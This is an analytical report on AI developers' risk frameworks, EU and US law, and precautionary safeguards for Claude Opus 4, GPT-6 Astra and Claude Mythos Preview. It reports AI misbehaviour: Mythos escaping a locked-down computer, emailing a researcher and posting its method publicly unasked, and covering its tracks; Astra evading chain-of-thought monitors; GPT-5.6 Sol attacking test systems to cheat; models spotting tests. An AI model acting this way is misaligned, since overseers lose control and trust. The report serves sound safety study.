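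The bigger objection to relying on monitoring is that it finds a risk only after the public has the model. That was tolerable with a flattering chatbot, which OpenAI could withdraw. It is much less tolerable when the harm is immediate or irreversible, and those are the harms that OpenAI's fifth criterion selects.

Incidents can also reveal a danger if the company investigates their cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, describes a plan for handling incidents. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. A response team looks for the root cause, and OpenAI then works on a longer-term solution. It may also hold a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons. The company can consider incidents when it reviews its framework, but no particular kind of incident obliges it to add a category.

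Outside testers who look for different risks can also find ones that a company hasn't listed. Apollo Research tested specifically for scheming and found something that OpenAI's framework didn't list. A company could get some of the benefit of open-ended testing by giving access to several groups with different concerns.

It's hard to say how many risks these methods find, because the evidence is mostly single cases like these, and neither of OpenAI's frameworks gives a count of dangers discovered through open-ended testing, monitoring or incidents. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had committed to using red-team findings to update its account of how harm could occur, and every company scored 10% or below on that point. If companies published how many hours they spent on open-ended testing and what new risks they found, readers could at least tell whether a short list resulted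 from a serious search.

### What the law requires

In February 2026, most attempts to manage these risks were still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, although a few jurisdictions had started to require some practices. The European Union goes furthest in requiring developers to look beyond a fixed list.

A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Every signatory must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also compile a wider list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking into account what they have learned from monitoring, serious incidents and near misses. They then analyse the risks on this list and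 decide which are "systemic", broadly meaning that they come from the most advanced models and could spread widely. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

This is close to the process that SaferAI looked for and didn't find in company frameworks. Its weakness is that the developer judges the candidate risks, so a company can complete every step without adding any to its list. OpenAI says it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, and its legal framework lists only the four that the Code specifies. The public document is only a summary, so OpenAI may have considered other risks and rejected them.

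California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has a closed list of catastrophic risks. A risk qualifies if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and if the incident involves a model that helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must cover these risks in their frameworks but don't have to search for others. Even a disastrous cyberattack could fall outside the definition if a person closely directed the model throughout.

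New York legislators revised the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for risks beyond those named | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least once a year |
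| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |

The incident rules could reveal unlisted dangers, but each law defines which incidents count. In California, a developer must report a model that deceives it outside a test in order to escape controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That could provide an early warning, since the rule doesn't require anyone to have been injured. A new kind of harm unrelated to weapons, crime or loss of control probably wouldn't qualify until the law changed. The state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

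### Whether legal force makes a list easier to change

The law seems to have lengthened some companies' lists already. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025, yet its legal framework includes harmful manipulation. The EU Code is the likely reason, because it mentions manipulation and California's law doesn't. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has separate thresholds for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the company's first edition lacked a year earlier. Microsoft may have had other reasons, but the timing fits the pattern at Stanford, where outside legislation prompted administrators to revise their rules.

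A company can put a danger on its list without deciding what test result would trigger a safeguard. OpenAI has three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, with descriptions and examples, but its public document has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

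Legal duties also make it harder for a company to drop a risk quietly. California requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within the same period. A signatory of the EU Code can't remove any of the four specified risks. The annual review does a little to correct the neglect of old rules that Schulz described.

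Developers have an incentive not to promise to look for dangers outside the legal list. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation, and that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to promise a search for unknown risks, because leaving out the promise isn't a violation but failing to keep it might be.

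One way around this is to keep two documents. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and uses a newer framework for specific legal duties. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. With two documents, a company can experiment in one without making every idea an enforceable promise, but its most ambitious commitments probably end up in the document with the least legal force. The severity thresholds can also differ. OpenAI's legal framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, while its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands.

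So far, laws have made it easier to add the dangers that lawmakers name and harder to remove them. They have had less effect on other dangers. The EU requires developers to search for these but lets them decide which to add. In California, a company that discovers an unlisted danger can still leave it off, as it could before the law, but adding it now carries the risk of a fine.

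## Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Even when a framework lists a danger, a company may want to release a model before tests have settled whether the model has reached the threshold. One response is precautionary activation, in which the company applies the threshold's safeguards because it can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

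### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added defences against persistent misuse and sophisticated non-state attackers. A model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

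According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to use ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model would need them. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but that model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the safeguards running before a model required them, and it wanted to start finding their faults early.

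The test results then made it hard to argue for anything weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out from rule-in evaluations. If a model does badly on a rule-out evaluation, testers can be confident it lacks the dangerous ability. A rule-in evaluation has a higher bar, and a model that clears it probably has the ability. Opus 4 did too well for the testers to rule out the dangerous ability, but not well enough for them to say it had crossed the threshold.

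### The biological weapons trial

The most direct evidence came from a trial that measured how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic hired outside participants, in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group could use only ordinary internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans on the key steps.

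The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divides the assisted score by the control score to get the "uplift", which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The uplift for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 in an earlier round.

Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift in the trial was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that bound to rule out the danger. This was sensible with such small groups. Both averages had a margin of 13 points, and if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have given an uplift of about 2.9.

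With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, which is below the upper bound. Anthropic also accepted a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as a sign of significant risk, but if that means the difference between the two scores, no model could have reached it either. The trial could therefore rule out significant risk or be inconclusive, but it could hardly have shown that a model was dangerous.

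The trial may also have overstated the danger. All the participants made critical mistakes, and writing a plan is much easier than building a weapon. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how uplift on paper translates into real-world uplift, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters.

Other tests didn't settle the question:

| Test | Bound set beforehand | Result for Opus 4 |
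|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable at 2.8 or less, significant added risk at 5 or more | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts allowed | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% points to ASL-3 | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Average score of human experts, 22.1% | Higher, but Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 | Better on 17 |
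| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The virology tasks were the most worrying, because Opus 4 scored above the upper bound on one of them. The image questions had saturated, so they no longer helped rule anything out. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, although Anthropic didn't think the human grading was very reliable. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model for three days and found substantially higher risk in parts of the process, but the model also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

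Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, even though its scores on the virology tasks, 55% and 64%, fell in the range meant to trigger more evaluation. The company pointed out that Sonnet 4 was below the upper bound, but scoring below that bound does not rule out the danger. The rest of the evidence was more reassuring, since Deloitte's experts thought Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. Still, the two decisions depended on judging the results as a whole, and a stricter evaluator could have put both models under ASL-3.

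### Safeguards on the day of release

In October 2024, seven months before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic published a non-binding outline of its ASL-3 safeguards. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Before the release, Anthropic added the classifiers to Sonnet 3.7 and offered outside researchers rewards for bypassing them. When Anthropic reran the biology questions from its ordinary safety tests on Opus 4 with the classifiers on, they blocked every harmful answer.

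To protect the model's weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a low enough limit would give the security team time to notice a theft.

At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold that triggered them also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on government bodies for chemical and nuclear assessments. It said the first version of its protections would "almost certainly not be perfect".

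### Was Anthropic being cautious or following its rules?

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from around the time of the release, points out that no binding American regulation of frontier AI backed the company's promises. A change Anthropic made on 14 May 2025 gives some support to the charge in the title. The old security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to stop. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, a group that by Anthropic's definition includes employees who can request temporary access to systems that process the model weights.

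Anthropic called this a minor revision. Defending against a company's own trusted engineers is very hard, and the change doesn't show that the safeguards were poor. But the timing was awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first applied it to a model.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a rule that required the company to apply the higher standard unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. On that reading, Anthropic had no choice once it failed to rule the danger out. It therefore deserves more credit for having the safeguards ready than for choosing to use them, although the company argued that it had done more than it was sure it needed to, and the announcement explains that the policy let it "err on the side of caution".

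The policy was well designed for this problem. Anthropic explains that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to work out whether they have crossed it. If the policy had required a definite finding, Opus 4 would have had weaker safeguards during the period of greatest doubt. Anthropic also kept the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were nearing the High threshold for biology, then in July released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, with a High rating, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had with Opus 4.

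### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, describes a High model as one that can either produce working attacks on well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Axios reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and that a later model scored 76% in November. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

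A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, with no human involved. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument, and OpenAI had not finished testing Astra when it published its notice of 7 August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI still acted on the assessment by encrypting and otherwise protecting Astra's weights, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and monitoring everything it did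 as an agent, including during training and tests. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

Some work stayed paused longer than the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that some Astra training and evaluations already met the requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting. Safety and alignment research would move to the new systems first. OpenAI had separately paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, in an incident that didn't involve Astra.

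OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the computing it watched over. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to stop the activity, whereas Columbia's engineers had been expected to prove that there was a danger.

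It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework exactly. The April 2025 version called for a halt to development of a Critical model until the company had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements. It could reply that these requirements were the missing specification, and that it hadn't yet found the model to be Critical. Both points are fair, but they mean OpenAI wrote the standard and decided which of its projects met it within the same few weeks. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a strict reading of the framework would have stopped more work.

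### The Critical finding and the release of Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) settled the question on 1 September by announcing that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the result was suspect because it might have seen the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used one it remembered.

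The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests run by experts, Astra also produced working attacks on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, though two products may not count as the "many" critical systems in the threshold. OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise, as it does for all its thresholds.

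Before releasing Astra, OpenAI needed safeguards that would stop malicious users from getting serious help with attacks, and that would detect and contain the model if it took harmful actions nobody had asked for. The company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as its framework requires, and released the model on 3 September.

OpenAI relied on refusals, classifiers and access limits to guard against malicious users. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers,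 so this calculation only illustrates why refusals alone aren't enough.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could do defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but that OpenAI blocked the creation of attacks. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, followed by approved defenders through Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's access programme for security professionals. OpenAI warned ordinary users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

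To test whether Astra would act without permission, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that seeing no failures doesn't show a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

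The monitoring meant to catch any remaining problems had become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responds that Astra is less inclined to break rules in the first place. That may be true, but monitoring is most valuable if OpenAI is wrong about this, and in that case Astra would be harder to catch than its predecessor.

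### GPT-6 Cyber

By contrast, the safety of OpenAI's specialised security models depends mostly on who can use them, because models that refuse to find and test flaws are useless to defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, responded to 95% of advanced security requests in testing. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, and the version for Daybreak Blue members to 2%.

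On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised work such as penetration testing. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks, according to CNA. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla considered highly serious. Mozilla had already begun releasing fixes.

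OpenAI also tested whether the model kept to the targets it had permission to attack. Without special instructions, it did so in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). At those rates, a customer running 10,000 similar jobs could expect about seven violations, down from about 550. The model had no violations in the tests when OpenAI added its standard instructions.

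Some security researchers object to the access limits on Daybreak Blue, arguing that attackers can use freely available models with the guardrails removed while defenders wait for approval (TechCrunch, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026). This objection is more serious the closer those models are to Astra in capability, because the limits then keep less of an advantage from attackers while still slowing down defenders.

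### How early each company prepared

Both companies ended up with safeguards in place when they released their models, but they did much of the work at different times.

| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in doubt | Helping novices with biological and similar weapons | Attacking well-defended computer systems without human help |
| State of the safeguards beforehand | Outline published in October 2024, classifiers tested on the previous model | Cyber safeguards for the High level since February 2026, no specified standard for Critical in April 2025 |
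| When the company announced that it couldn't rule out the threshold | At release, May 2025 | 7 August 2026, during development |
| What it held back | Nothing reported | Work that didn't meet the new security requirements, and parts of the release |
| Finding at release | Undetermined | Critical |

Anthropic did most of its preparation before the doubt arose. It built its safeguards, which take time S in the earlier formula for safety margins, while its models were still below the threshold. OpenAI published its doubts about Astra only 27 days before the release and had to do much of the work in that time.

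OpenAI had already been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) shows that its programme for defenders was running in June. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two new access tiers three days after the notice about Astra, probably too soon for the notice to have prompted them. The July break-in had also forced the company to start securing its research systems.

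OpenAI also had a harder problem than Anthropic, which needed its new safeguards mainly when customers started using Opus 4. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI has to protect it from the moment the ability might appear. If the company starts preparing only after the first alarming test, it is already late, because the model has been running internally for some time. OpenAI could have reduced this delay by working out a Critical standard in 2025, when it still expected to revise its framework before any model reached that level.

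### The case for acting on doubt

A simple calculation shows why a company shouldn't wait until it is sure. Let p be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, L the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

p × L > C

If there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, precautions are worthwhile whenever the harm would be more than 20 times their cost. A company that waits until the chance is above 50% is acting as though the harm would be at most twice the cost, which is implausible for a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people.

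Saying that a threshold "cannot be ruled out" means that p isn't negligible, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a number. One evaluator might use the phrase when p is 1%, and another only when it reaches 20%. The burden of taking precautions can also affect the decision. Anthropic's classifiers required a moderate amount of extra computing and wrongly blocked some harmless requests. OpenAI's precautions also required extra computing, but they delayed a flagship model by weeks as well, so OpenAI had a much stronger incentive to decide that the danger could be ruled out.

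Applying safeguards as a precaution can also weaken a company's incentive to finish testing. Once the safeguards are on, the company gains little from learning whether the model needed them, except perhaps a chance to switch them off. OpenAI kept testing Astra and reached a firm conclusion within a month. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4. Leaving the question unresolved is tolerable for a model that already has the safeguards, but the company then knows less about how quickly its models are approaching the next threshold.

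### When every model gets the same rating

A precautionary rating distinguishes between models only if some models don't get it. So far, both companies have sometimes withheld it. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 alongside Opus 4 under ASL-3, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High three days after saying that Astra might be Critical.

Ruling out a threshold gets harder as the tests saturate. Suppose a company has ten models, two of which are dangerous, and a rule-out test that only the dangerous ones pass. A year later, all ten of its new models pass, though eight are still harmless, so the company can't rule out any of them. It will protect all ten, which is safe, but the rating no longer shows which ones need the most attention.

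OpenAI was close to this position with its High level for cybersecurity in December 2025, when it began planning for every new model to reach that level. By the time it tested Astra, OpenAI had retired its two main tests for High because models had saturated them. This is arguably progress, since the stronger safeguards had become a minimum standard and nobody needed to argue about them for each release. But harmless models are then burdened with protections they don't need, and staff who see the same warning every time may start to treat it as a formality.

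For biology, OpenAI has introduced three tests meant to show whether a model is approaching the next level, Critical, all based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra didn't reach the indicative threshold on any of them. On the test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI acknowledges that these thresholds are difficult to set. It chose them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the experts were too optimistic, a model could become dangerous while OpenAI still believed it had ruled the danger out, and precautionary activation would never begin.

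Precaution also depends on which dangers a framework lists. Nobody can rule out every harm a model might cause, so a company that required safeguards against anything it couldn't rule out would never release a model. Tying the rule to named thresholds makes it workable. When OpenAI's staff became worried about Astra, they could point to two written conditions and argue that the model might meet one of them, but the testers who thought something was off about the sycophantic GPT-4o update had no such condition to cite. OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so no amount of uncertainty about how well a model can manipulate people triggers the framework's safeguards.

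## Claude Mythos Preview and a capability without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, mainly because the model was so good at hacking. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic had no written rule for how much hacking ability was too much, or for what to do when a model reached that level.

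### A 24-hour review before staff used the model

In its system card for the model, Anthropic reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities. The company had normally let staff use a new version as soon as routine tests during training suggested it was ready. But it worried that this model might damage Anthropic's systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model in tools where it can act on its own, such as the coding program Claude Code.

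Only a small group could use the model during the review. Specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests at once. They replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff, pressed the model to steal its own weights, and checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The model refused to steal anything, and the specialists found no sign that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals, although it sometimes invented steps in its work. Research leaders approved the model, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

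The review missed the worst behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only after staff had started using the model. In one later test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a locked-down computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions before the final one.

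Anthropic explains that its automated tester was bad at imitating very long working sessions, and that a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of real use. Clear cases of a model covering its tracks were also so rare, at fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, that a longer review of the same kind would probably have missed them too.

The review also covered whether the model would misbehave, but the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model was mostly that other people could misuse it.

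### What the model could do

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, and could often turn them into working attacks with very little human help.

One test used 50 groups of crashes that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147. A model had to pick a promising bug and use it to run code of its choice. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably.

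That result makes the model's ability look broader than it was. Almost every successful run used the same two bugs, and the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences that would normally contain an attack. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two bugs. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

Outside testers also ran a harder test of whether the model could break out of a sandbox, and it failed to find any new way through a properly configured system with up-to-date software.

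### Hacking in earlier versions of the policy

People had already identified hacking as a danger. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's October 2024 policy stated that "Cyber Operations" capabilities "require significant investigation". This was a promise to study the problem, much like OpenAI's Research Categories, and it set no capability level at which Anthropic had to act.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into two. The February 2026 rewrite had thresholds in four areas: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The published summaries of three further revisions, up to the end of May 2026, mention no threshold for hacking either.

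The rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day staff started using Mythos Preview. By then, Anthropic had already seen early signs that the model was very capable. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, had worried when the rewrite came out that hacking wasn't a major category, and later called it "kind of wild" that Anthropic had left hacking out while knowing about the model. This is a fair criticism, although signs of strong general ability aren't the same as evidence that a model can break into a browser.

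The policy's definition of catastrophe may explain part of the gap. Anthropic writes that the policy covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company's separate compliance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A wave of cyberattacks could easily do $1 billion in damage without threatening civilisation.

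The two standards help explain why Anthropic concludes in the system card that catastrophic risks "remain low", even though the same document announces that it withheld the model because of what attackers might do with it. The card's summary of the risks covers the four areas in the policy, which don't include hacking.

### Project Glasswing

According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Instead of a general release, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, through which it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws. The terms allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity.

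Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined Anthropic in the project. More than 40 other organisations received access. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April.

Anthropic's main safeguard was choosing who could use the model. It also monitored use for three kinds of activity: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those that are sometimes innocent but very dangerous, such as building working attacks; and those that defenders do all the time, such as looking for flaws. It didn't block any of them, because its partners needed the model for this work. For later models with similar capabilities that anyone could use, Anthropic planned to block the first kind, and the second in most cases.

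In mid-May Anthropic still considered the model too powerful for general release, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). A restricted release like this is meant to give defenders a head start, which lasts only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. How long a head start Anthropic could expect depends partly on whether Mythos Preview was an unusual leap or an early result of a trend that other companies were also following.

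### Was it a jump?

The British AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides some of the best independent evidence in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute had built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

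| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Anthropic's test of reproducing known flaws in 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox bugs exploited in Anthropic's test | 1 | 4 |

The first row looks like a jump from nothing, while the second and third look like large but ordinary improvements. Both descriptions can be true, as in the 30-token example. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finishes 30% of its attempts would get each step right about 96.3% of the time.

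In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah reports that it finished six of ten attempts. That would correspond to a success rate of about 98.4% per step, so a gain of two percentage points on each step would be enough to double the number of completed attacks. These percentages are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry a failed step.

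Ten attempts are also very few. If two versions each had a 45% chance of finishing, their completion counts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished that one before, so the improvement is probably real.

Mythos Preview was much less exceptional on short, separate hacking tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it completed more than 85% of the AI Security Institute's "Apprentice" tasks, about the same as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Those tasks may be too easy to separate the top models, but the article describes similar results at several levels of difficulty. The institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could do before April 2025.

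The field was also speeding up. In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The revision raised the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend.

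It was unclear whether these results had started a new trend or were a one-time jump. But two companies beat the forecast at around the same time, which makes it less likely that Anthropic had stumbled on something unique. It also suggests that Glasswing's partners had months rather than years before others could get a comparable model.

Anthropic looked for a jump in general ability using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score for each of about 300 models. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of its last three models marked the break.

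Progress had sped up, but the range is too wide to tell by how much. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score very uncertain, and the later slope depends on only a few models. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and Anthropic didn't know whether the faster pace would continue. Because the index measures general ability, it can't show how much hacking ability in particular had improved.

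The evidence for a leap is strongest for complete attacks on poorly defended networks and weaker for the individual skills involved, which had been improving quickly for at least a year. A developer that watched only those skills could have been caught unprepared. The AI Security Institute says its simulated networks had no one defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

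### Worn-out tests and late discoveries

Anthropic also had trouble assessing the dangers that did have thresholds. It writes that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". That left Anthropic with less reliable evidence, such as trends in past results and reports from staff who used the model. It concluded that the model hadn't reached the threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

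The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons applied to any model that could "significantly help" groups backed by experts. Anthropic acknowledged that, on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models had already met it, because they make almost any scientist more productive. The company decided that the threshold meant something like constant access to a world-leading expert, found that Mythos Preview fell short of that, and said it would probably revise the wording.

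Seven weeks later Anthropic changed the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". This is close to what the research on Stanford would predict, since Anthropic based a decision on a new interpretation before writing it into the rule. The interpretation was sensible and Anthropic was open about it, but it chose the narrower meaning while assessing a model that would have failed the broader one.

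Anthropic had also found mistakes late in the process. A bug had limited some tests to 200,000 tokens even for models that could handle a million, which could have made those models look weaker than they were. Anthropic reran the tests on Opus 4.6 and found that its earlier conclusions still held. It also found that its version of a public hacking benchmark had marked some correct answers as wrong.

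A more worrying mistake affected the monitoring of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that, in about 8% of one stage of training, the software that graded the model could see its chain of thought. A model that is rewarded partly for its written reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people who read it will learn less about what the model is doing. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and another released model, and Anthropic didn't know how much difference it had made.

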